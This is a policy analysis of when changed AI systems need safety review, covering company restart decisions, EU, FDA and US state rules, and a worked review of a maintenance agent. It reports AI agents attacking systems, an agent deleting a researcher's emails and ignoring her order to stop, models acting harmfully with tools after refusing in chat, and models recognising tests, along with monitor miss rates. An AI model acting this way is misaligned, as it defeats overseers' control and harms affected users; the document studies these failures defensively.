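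Some of the rules still apply after the run has started. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, whereas the August rules only expected staff to pause it. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, staff must start a plan to pause every affected run. Auditors must have enough access to check the evidence, and the company must publish the findings of its investigations into serious incidents.

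The dissent report is a good idea because it is required every time, so an objector does not have to volunteer, as they would to write the optional minority opinion in a DOE review. It would be stronger if the writer came from outside the project, as IEC 61511 requires of at least one assessor. The veto also improves on the arrangement at Bayer, where the operating team decided to start the unit.

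A safety case does not replace a check of the actual system, though. It might correctly show that a run is safe if the network is closed, when a technician has left a connection open that morning. Reviewers would find the open connection during the PSSR and could see from the safety case why it matters.

The guidelines also leave a large gap, since they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by employees or customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's long-horizon model caused trouble during internal use, so the guidelines would not have required a safety case for its restart. In November, OpenAI said it also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

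OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, three days before it resumed training. By late October, the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead covered large-scale attacks by its own agents, according to an OpenAI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026).

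### Should companies approve their own restarts?

Neither company named the person who approved its summer restarts. Under OpenAI's written procedure, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. In November, OpenAI wrote that the group "may" review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient at each stage, wording that does not require a review.

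There are decent arguments for leaving the decision with the company. Its engineers know the systems best and can find and repair a fault within days, while an outside team might need weeks to learn how the clusters work. OpenAI stopped training twice despite the cost, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when a release would have brought in money. Nuclear practice also offers some support, since DOE lets a contractor approve its own restart after a major modification.

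The main objection is that the company also bears the cost of each day of delay, so it has a reason to hurry, as Bayer did when it restarted its unit while short of methomyl. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, argued in an essay in October that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he blames the rush from one launch to the next and wants AI laboratories to have the kind of backup systems that keep one human error from causing a disaster at a nuclear plant or an airport.

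Internal dissent also depends on people feeling free to object. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then published an open letter warning that staff might become afraid to discuss risks. The company replied that the researchers had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an employee asked to write a dissent report may well consider the case when deciding how blunt to be.

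Both companies have begun to give outside organizations internal access. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It lets METR see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

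Apollo plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Safety cases rest on claims like these. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

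The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But he argued that the arrangement falls short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI instead gives each group the access its assessment needs, which can include unreleased models, source code and training data.

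For restarts, the timing of outside review matters at least as much as the amount of access. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so a report that took four months to write would arrive long after training had resumed. Evaluators who already work inside the company could read the safety case and the dissent report before the restart, repeat one or two of the tests, and record whether they agree. Even if METR or Apollo had no veto, a written objection from either would be awkward for the executives who have to sign.

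## Rules on when a changed AI system must be reviewed again

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves which restarts needed a review. Some laws and company policies do specify changes that require a developer to reassess an AI system. Most focus on new models, although a new tool can greatly extend what an agent can do without a change to its model.

| Rule | What triggers a review | What the company must show | Must use wait? |
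|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The system still meets the Act's requirements | Yes, though the company often assesses itself |
| EU code of practice, most capable models | A material change to the model, its tools or its use | The risks are still acceptable | Yes, if the developer makes the change deliberately |
| US rules on medical devices | A significant change outside an authorised plan | The device is still safe and effective | Yes, until the regulator authorises it |
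| California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | A published report on the model and its risks | No, the report can appear on release day |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A deployment that might reach a capability threshold | Safeguards are sufficient | Yes, until OpenAI's own leaders decide |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A significantly more capable model | A published analysis of its risks | No fixed wait |

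### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or decides who can get a loan. Before such a system goes on the market or into service, its provider, normally the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment. *Article 3*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's definitions, defines this as demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements cover risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. For hiring and credit software, the provider does the assessment itself.

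*Article 43.4*, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment "in the event of a substantial modification". This applies even if the same organisation keeps using the system and nobody sells it on. A change is a substantial modification if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

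The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, is slightly broader than the definition. It calls for a new assessment after a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A company often can't tell whether a change has affected accuracy or security until it has tested the changed system. That doubt is enough to require an assessment under the recital, but under the definition the company could decide after very little testing that nothing relevant had changed. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own, so the definition's narrower wording could prevail in a dispute.

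If a system keeps learning while in use, its provider can describe beforehand how the algorithm and its performance will change, and the Act does not count those changes as substantial modifications. For example, a provider of hiring software could plan to retrain it every month on new applications and set limits on how far its error rates may move. Retraining within those limits would not need a new assessment. If the provider then had the software score video interviews as well, the plan would not cover that change.

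This gives providers a reason to describe future changes vaguely. If "the agent may connect to other business software" counted as a plan, a provider could add almost any tool without a new assessment. The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by the Brussels think tank CERRE. The guidelines will be much more useful if they specify how detailed a plan has to be.

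Companies do not have to follow the high-risk rules yet. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### New tools in the EU code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these already apply. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, which could pose "systemic" risks such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

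The chapter is for providers of such models "and not AI systems", according to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025). But when developers assess a model's risks, they must consider "other software into which the model may be integrated", as far as they can reasonably foresee it. They submit a Model Report before release and update it as the risks evolve (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

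An update is due when something materially undermines the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The code's examples include giving the model additional tools and changing how AI systems use it. The developer repeats the full risk assessment before each update, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The developer must finish that assessment before releasing a deliberate change, but does not need the AI Office's approval.

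The code deals with tools more directly than the other rules compared here, but its test of a material change applies to the model as a whole. Giving every ChatGPT subscriber an agent with a browser and a terminal would be a strong reason to update the report, while one customer connecting the same model to a database would barely change the risks the developer had assessed for millions of users.

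Regulators also need a way to decide when a retrained model counts as a new one. The EU's Joint Research Centre has examined how to measure how much a modification changes a model's behaviour, as one part of that decision. Such a measurement would be more informative than a version number, because a minor update can change behaviour considerably. The measurement should include tasks that use tools, since a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out when it has tools.

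### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for planned changes. The manufacturer of a medical device generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is slow for software that developers want to retrain several times a year. The agency therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application to market the device. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

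A plan has three parts, which the FDA also set out in its 2024 notice of the guidance:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and introduce them.
- The impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking the agency again, provided it follows the protocol (Mondaq, *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*).

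Take a program that marks brain scans on which it detects signs of bleeding. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on images from more types of scanner, so the description names those scanners. The impact assessment notes a risk that the program will get worse on the scanners it already handles well. The protocol therefore requires a test on 200 scans that show bleeding and that the developers have kept out of the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the results are as follows:

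| Scans that show bleeding | Found by the old version | Found by the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 160 from familiar scanners | 150 (94%) | 144 (90%) |
| 40 from new scanners | 28 (70%) | 38 (95%) |
| All 200 | 178 (89%) | 182 (91%) |

The new version is better overall but misses 16 bleeds on the familiar scanners, where the old one missed 10. The manufacturer could release it if the protocol set only an overall minimum of 90 percent, but not if the protocol also required the new version to do no worse than the old one on any group of scanners.

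The plan's main advantage is that the manufacturer has to set the pass mark before it knows the result. At Texas City and Bayer, startup was already under way or close when staff judged whether unfinished checks mattered. A plan agreed months earlier leaves less room for such late judgements.

But the plan covers only changes the manufacturer can describe. If the program started ordering treatment by itself, the change would fall outside the plan and probably need a new authorisation. The developer of a general-purpose agent would find such a plan harder to write, because its customers will connect tools that do not exist yet. The developer could still commit to a standard test for a class of tools, such as those that can delete data.

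### Frontier models in California, Illinois and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), so the developer does not have to give anyone time to read it before the release.

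The law does not define "substantially modified". But computing used for fine-tuning and other later changes counts toward the law's threshold, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model falls under the law.

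Connecting a model to a database uses no training compute, so it can't put the model above the threshold. If the model is already above it, the connection probably doesn't create a "modified version", because the model itself doesn't change. Courts have not yet settled this.

The law also covers only catastrophes, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply without considering whether its agent might delete a small company's data.

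Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Mayer Brown notes that the framework must explain how they assess risks and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Unlike the transparency reports, the framework covers internal use, but each developer still chooses its own tests and standards.

Illinois's SB 315 has the same trigger for transparency reports, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. An annual audit would usually come too late to stop a particular change, but it could reveal that a company had been skipping its own reviews.

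New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, probably has much the same trigger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of both the California law and the amended New York law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists transparency reports among the duties the states share.

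### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

The latest version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks. An existing model can need another review if significant new features make its earlier reports out of date. This is similar to management of change in a chemical plant, which also depends on whether the old analysis still holds. When OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, it assessed the product together with its tools.

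People can still disagree about what a threshold requires. In February 2026, safety experts said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when that capability came "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. By July, the models that attacked Hugging Face had been working alone for days, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). If OpenAI's reading is right, letting an agent run for longer can change which safeguards it needs, so a longer time limit should itself trigger a review.

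OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not appear to have published the new version by the start of December. On November 5, it still used the existing levels to rate a new model "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

OpenAI reviews a model's safety before internal use and before release to judge whether the protections are sufficient for "the model's capabilities and access". Considering access is sensible, but the reviews take place when a model moves to a new stage. If an employee gives an internal agent write access to a live database, the change may not prompt a review because the agent is still at the internal stage.

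OpenAI's leaders have also proposed a rule for the whole industry. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of December 1. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. They would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

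perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words (strictly, word fragments) in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to 1/4 lowers the perplexity to 4, which is better. Connecting the model to a database leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so perplexity stays the same even if the agent has become more dangerous. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

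Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases the timing of reviews more on elapsed time. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the policy does not require staff to stop using the model in the meantime.

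One threshold in the policy does depend on what a system can access. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Access to a customer's database would rarely qualify. Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards as the last Risk Report described them, or to report the differences, generally in the next report. The public might therefore not learn that Anthropic had relaxed a limit until months later.

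Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The policy requires outside review only in some cases, mainly when a "highly capable" model is involved and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version of the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the "highly capable" condition "a very high bar". The current policy took effect on July 8, about three weeks before Anthropic disclosed its models' intrusions, and no later revision appears to be public.

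### Three changes to a hiring agent

Suppose a large European employer uses an agent to read job applications and draft a shortlist, and the high-risk rules are in force. The agent runs on a frontier model. It can read the applicant database but not edit it, and it uses an outside service to extract qualifications from CVs. The table below shows how the rules would probably apply to three changes. It leaves out the FDA's rules because hiring software is not a medical device.

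| Rule | A new version of the model | Write access to the database | The CV service's supplier alters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | Probably | Yes, if it affects compliance and someone notices |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the change is material | Unlikely for one customer | Unlikely |
| State laws on frontier models | Yes, if new or substantially modified | Probably not | No |
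| OpenAI's framework | Yes, if it might reach a threshold | Only if OpenAI introduces it as a significant feature | No |
| Anthropic's policy | Separate analysis only if significantly more capable | No automatic trigger | No |

All the rules can apply to a new model version, but some would not require a review after a small update that makes the agent worse at this particular job. An employer whose supplier switches models automatically may not know there is anything to review.

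Write access changes the consequences of the agent's mistakes. When the agent could only read, a recruiter could correct a wrong rejection in its draft. With write access, it could mark an applicant as rejected, or delete the record, before anyone looked. That affects human oversight and security, two of the Act's requirements, so the case for a new conformity assessment is strong. Most of the other rules would not apply, because the model and its capabilities have not changed.

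The supplier's change is the hardest to notice. If the CV service begins to drop foreign degrees that it can't match to a list, the agent works as before but shortlists fewer foreign applicants. Under the EU definition, it does not matter who made the change. The Act also requires a provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, but it does not specifically require suppliers to announce every change. Many free and open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement requirement. Where applicable, the FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to get a written agreement that suppliers will report relevant changes before making them.

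Testing can partly make up for missing notices. The employer could run the same 200 CVs through the service every night and compare the answers with the previous night's. If the change affects 2 percent of CVs at random, the chance that at least one of the 200 reveals it is:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = about 98 percent

If a change affects only 1 CV in 1,000, the chance of detecting it in the sample falls to about 18 percent. The sample should therefore include many unusual cases, such as foreign degrees, and any unexplained difference should prompt a review.

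### Who is responsible when the customer adds the tool?

In this example, the employer, not the agent's developer, gave the agent write access. The AI Act calls the employer a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Deployers normally have lighter duties than providers, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system. But a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider and must do the new conformity assessment. The same happens if it turns a general assistant into a hiring tool. The original provider must then generally cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

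This gives the duty to whoever made the change, which is fair, but an employer that makes a change may know very little about the model. It can test what the agent does to a copy of its database, but it can't examine how the developer trained the model, and it may not learn that the developer has adjusted a monitor. Without the developer's help, its assessment could involve little more than filling in a form.

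The employer does not usually also become the provider of the underlying model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on that role only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Adding a tool involves no training, so it does not reach that threshold.

The American rules considered here don't transfer responsibility in this way. The state laws apply to companies that train frontier models, not to their customers. An FDA plan covers the manufacturer's own changes, so a hospital can't rely on it to add its own tool. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are promises about the companies' own conduct.

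None of these rules would have required a review before PocketOS's coding agent got access to the company's live database. Ordinary coding software is not high-risk under EU law, the model had not changed, and the possible loss was far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. In a chemical plant, by contrast, the employer must confirm that the process it runs is ready, no matter who designed the equipment.

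Contracts could close part of this gap. A developer could list the tools and permissions it has tested with its agent, and the customer could agree to review any others before enabling them. Each would also have to warn the other before changing its part of the system. Otherwise the customer might rely on test results from an earlier version of the agent.

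## A worked review for an AI agent given a new tool

A company that connects an agent to a new tool can carry out a PSSR even if no law requires one. The following case and its numbers are invented, except where a source is named.

An agent at a chemical company reads the plants' logs and drafts maintenance requests, which human planners check and submit. The company now wants the agent to submit the requests itself and to reschedule interlock tests. The agent would take about 1,000 such actions a day across all the company's plants. The setting is realistic, since maintenance is one of four main areas of AI use in an HSE report based on about 250 cases, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*.

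### Deciding that this is a change

The IT department treats the new connection as routine because the model and its instructions stay the same. The process safety manager disagrees because a bad submission can send a crew to open the wrong pump, whereas a bad draft wastes only a minute of a planner's time. A postponed test can also leave a broken interlock undiscovered. Postponing a yearly test by a month twelve times would stretch the interval to two years and roughly double the interlock's average chance of failing when needed.

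The new connection might not trigger a PSSR in the United States. British law applies more clearly because HSE requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work.

The manager writes a change request and takes personal responsibility for the risk, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends for AI developers. She attaches a one-page specification. The agent may create requests and move an interlock test to any date before its deadline. It may not delete or close requests, record a test as done, or change a deadline.

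### The hazard analysis

The team starts with how the plant tests its interlocks and only then turns to the model. A report published by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, recommends this order. The team then does a hazard and operability study, using guide words to prompt questions about what could go wrong. Traditional guide words include "more" and "late". HSE scientist Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, added some for AI, and the team borrows four of them:

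| Guide word | What the agent might do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Read "trip test OK" in a log as a record of the wrong interlock's test, and postpone a test nobody has done | Only signed test records count as evidence |
| Overconfidence | Ask for a pump to be opened because of one odd reading | A planner approves any request that takes equipment out of service |
| Drift | Postpone tests slightly more often each month | Fixed deadlines and a monthly count of postponements |
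| Generalisation failure | Mishandle a type of interlock that is new to the plant | No rescheduling of new types until someone has tested the agent on them |
| More | Submit hundreds of requests in an hour and bury an urgent one | A limit of 10 actions an hour at each plant |

Chambers tried the method on a self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory. For example, the vehicle might mistake a reflective floor for open space, which the method classes as "misinterpretation". HSE funded the work, but it is not HSE policy, and the worksheets are conceptual.

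The trial also included a layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by each safeguard's chance of failing. In one scenario, a navigation error occurs once in ten years. Four safeguards follow: the vehicle's own fault detector, an operator who can override it remotely, a separate laser-based system and an emergency stop button. The result is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 collision in a million years

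The target was 1 in 100,000 years, so the vehicle appears to pass easily. But according to the worksheet, the fault detector could fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data. The override and the stop button also both need an alert operator. If the detector fails whenever the AI does, and a distracted operator uses neither manual control, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000 years, which is ten times the target. Chambers concluded that layers can't be assumed to be independent, so the team does not count the agent's own caution and a monitor built on the same model as separate safeguards.

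Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected hazard and operability studies for a coding agent inside an AI company because such studies assume well-defined parts with a clear design intent. They used three other industrial methods that look at how people, software and rules interact. They found that safeguards can weaken together through decisions that are each reasonable but all reduce the safety margin, such as when staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the work grows.

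The researchers worked from public documents about a generic company, so they have not shown that this happens in practice. The team finds it plausible enough to ask in its own study what would happen if every safeguard became slightly looser over a year. The team concludes that nobody would notice, because each safeguard has a different owner. The safety manager therefore agrees to review all the exceptions together every quarter.

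### Comparing the real system with its specification

The reviewers log in to a copy of the maintenance software with the agent's account and try everything the specification forbids. They manage to delete a request and mark a test as done. The software has only one suitable role, "planner", which includes both permissions. The agent had never used either permission, so its logs looked fine.

The reviewers also record the versions of the model, its instructions, the tool, the monitor and the program that runs the agent. They record default settings too, because an update can change them. From version 2.1.283, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code starts terminal sessions on every plan in "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Earlier versions did this by default on only some plans, so an update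 could remove the approval prompts a company relied on unless the company had chosen the setting itself.

Users also loosen settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Reviewers therefore have to inspect the settings in use, which may no longer match the approved configuration.

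### Tests with faulty tool responses

Software can return the same error whether or not it saved a change, so the agent can't tell from the error alone which happened. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) counts an error as mishandled if the agent repeats a change that was already saved, or if a change that was not saved never takes effect. The agent can avoid both mistakes by checking the record before it tries again.

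The testers produce each kind of error 40 times. When the error appears after the change has been saved, the agent repeats the change in 6 of the 40 trials. A duplicate request wastes a crew's time, but a repeated postponement is more serious because the tool asks for the number of days to add. If the agent adds 14 days twice, the test moves by 28 days. The engineers fix this without relying on the agent to stop repeating changes. They make the tool take a calendar date, so that repeating a postponement does no harm, and give each request a unique number so that the software can reject duplicates.

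The testers then make the tool return an empty list while the database is offline, to see whether the agent concludes that no tests are due. They also try old data labeled with today's date and a contractor's log note that contains a planted instruction. After each trial, they check what changed in the database as well as what the agent reported.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. It did not stop when she told it to. A stop control should therefore work without the model's cooperation, for example by disabling the agent's account.

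The plant rehearses this at night, without warning the shift. The supervisor recognises the problem quickly, but only an administrator on the day shift can disable the account, and reaching him takes 26 minutes. In that time, the agent could take four or five more actions under the limit of 10 an hour, or 780 without the limit, at one every two seconds. Carlucci and colleagues identified the same weakness in their coding agent scenario, in which someone rightly decides to stop the agent but the organisation's procedure delays the shutdown.

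The team then tries to undo the agent's changes by restoring the previous night's copy of the schedule, but this also wipes out nine changes that planners made in the meantime. On the second attempt, the team reverses only the actions logged under the agent's account. Some effects can't be reversed, such as a crew having opened a pump, so a planner has to approve requests for such work beforehand.

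### What clean test runs can prove

Suppose the agent completes n test runs, each ending in one action, and none of the actions is harmful. If the true chance of harm in each run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

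The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the limit is 1 percent. At 1,000 actions a day, that still allows 10 harmful actions a day. The agent may be much safer, but 300 runs aren't enough to show it. A limit of 1 in 10,000, or one harmful action every ten days, needs about 30,000 clean runs. Checking them at two minutes each would take a person 1,000 hours. A single harmful action among the runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

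Repeating the same test adds less evidence than the formula implies. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 were independent, the limit for each model would be 0.4 percent. If a scenario tends to give the same result every time, the evidence is closer to that from 72 runs, and the limit is about 4 percent.

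The tests also have to resemble the work. *SEAM* (2026) compares computer-using agents' answers when shown a harmful task with their actions when given the same task to carry out. One model, DS-V4.1 with its thinking mode off, answered "stop" on 277 tasks but took the harmful action on 189 of them, or 68 percent. The lowest rate among the five configurations tested was 16 percent. A refusal in conversation doesn't reliably predict what a model will do with tools, so the plant can't rely on asking the agent whether it would postpone an overdue test.

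The evidence is weaker still if the model recognises tests. Suppose it recognises 80 percent of the runs and always behaves well in those. Only 60 of the 300 clean runs then provide evidence about its behaviour at work, and the limit rises from 1 to 5 percent. If it recognises every run, the runs set no limit. Testers usually can't measure the share of runs a model recognises, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

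In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the models mistook real systems for a simulation, and this seems to have affected what they did. The plant can give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested by using real logs and equipment names, and by sending its submissions to a holding queue during normal work.

Even 30,000 representative runs would test only one action at a time. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI a lesson from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. At the plant, the agent could postpone two tests correctly and still leave both interlocks on one reactor close to their deadlines. The engineers therefore program the scheduling software to refuse any date past a deadline, and to refuse to postpone the tests of two interlocks that protect the same vessel. These rules hold whatever the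 model does, so the plant needs much less evidence that the model behaves well.

### Calibrating the monitor

A monitor gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Above a chosen score, it blocks the action and alerts a planner. To choose the score, the team mixes 200 planted harmful actions with 2,000 harmless ones from old records:

| Blocking score | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | False alarms a day at 1,000 actions |
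|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 (2%) | 200 (10%) | 100 |
| 50 | 16 (8%) | 40 (2%) | 20 |
| 80 | 50 (25%) | 6 (0.3%) | 3 |

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. Lowering the score from 50 to 30 catches one more harmful action about every 17 days but adds about 80 false alarms a day. That is around 1,300 false alarms for each extra catch, or about 110 hours of planners' time at five minutes per alarm. Preventing a dangerous postponement may justify that time, but preventing a duplicate request does not. The team sets the score at 30 for rescheduling, which is rare, and at 50 for requests.

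Anthropic had to make the same trade-off for the classifier in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Adding a slower second check reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions, so the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

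The choice of planted cases matters at least as much as the score, because a monitor that does very well on obvious attacks can do badly on vague requests. The full classifier missed only 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, a third of its miss rate on the real cases. On AmPermBench, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, auto mode missed 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81 percent, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Another AI model did much of that test's labelling, and some of the misses may be file edits that the classifier never checks.

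Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. The plant's planted cases should therefore include instructions such as "sort out the overdue tests on unit 4", which could mean doing the tests or moving their dates.

The team also withholds 50 of the planted cases from the engineers who adjust the monitor. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, did something similar for Anthropic, testing an improved classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.

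### How well people review an agent's requests

The plant wants a person to approve every postponement. Recent studies suggest that this is a much weaker safeguard than it sounds.

Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the automatic alternative to human approval. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they may have taken less care than an employee would. But two studies by other researchers also found that people approve many bad requests.

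In the first study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions. Some requests, such as sending an approved person a file that the agent had filled with forbidden data, were harmful only in combination with earlier steps. In the second, Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day in which an agent tried seven actions nobody had asked for.

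| Study | What people saw | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A permission prompt | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of the action | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The full history in order of time | 33% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A statement of the combined consequence | 24% |
| Yan | A prompt for every action | About 40% |

More information clearly helped in Hossain and colleagues' study, but the combined statement's advantage over the full history could be due to chance. Volunteers who saw the statement took about twice as long as those who saw only a short description, and they approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (86 percent, compared with 92 percent).

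A poor approver also adds little to a good monitor. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and people rejected only 6 of those, or 5 percent. If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16. These counts are small, but they suggest that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot.

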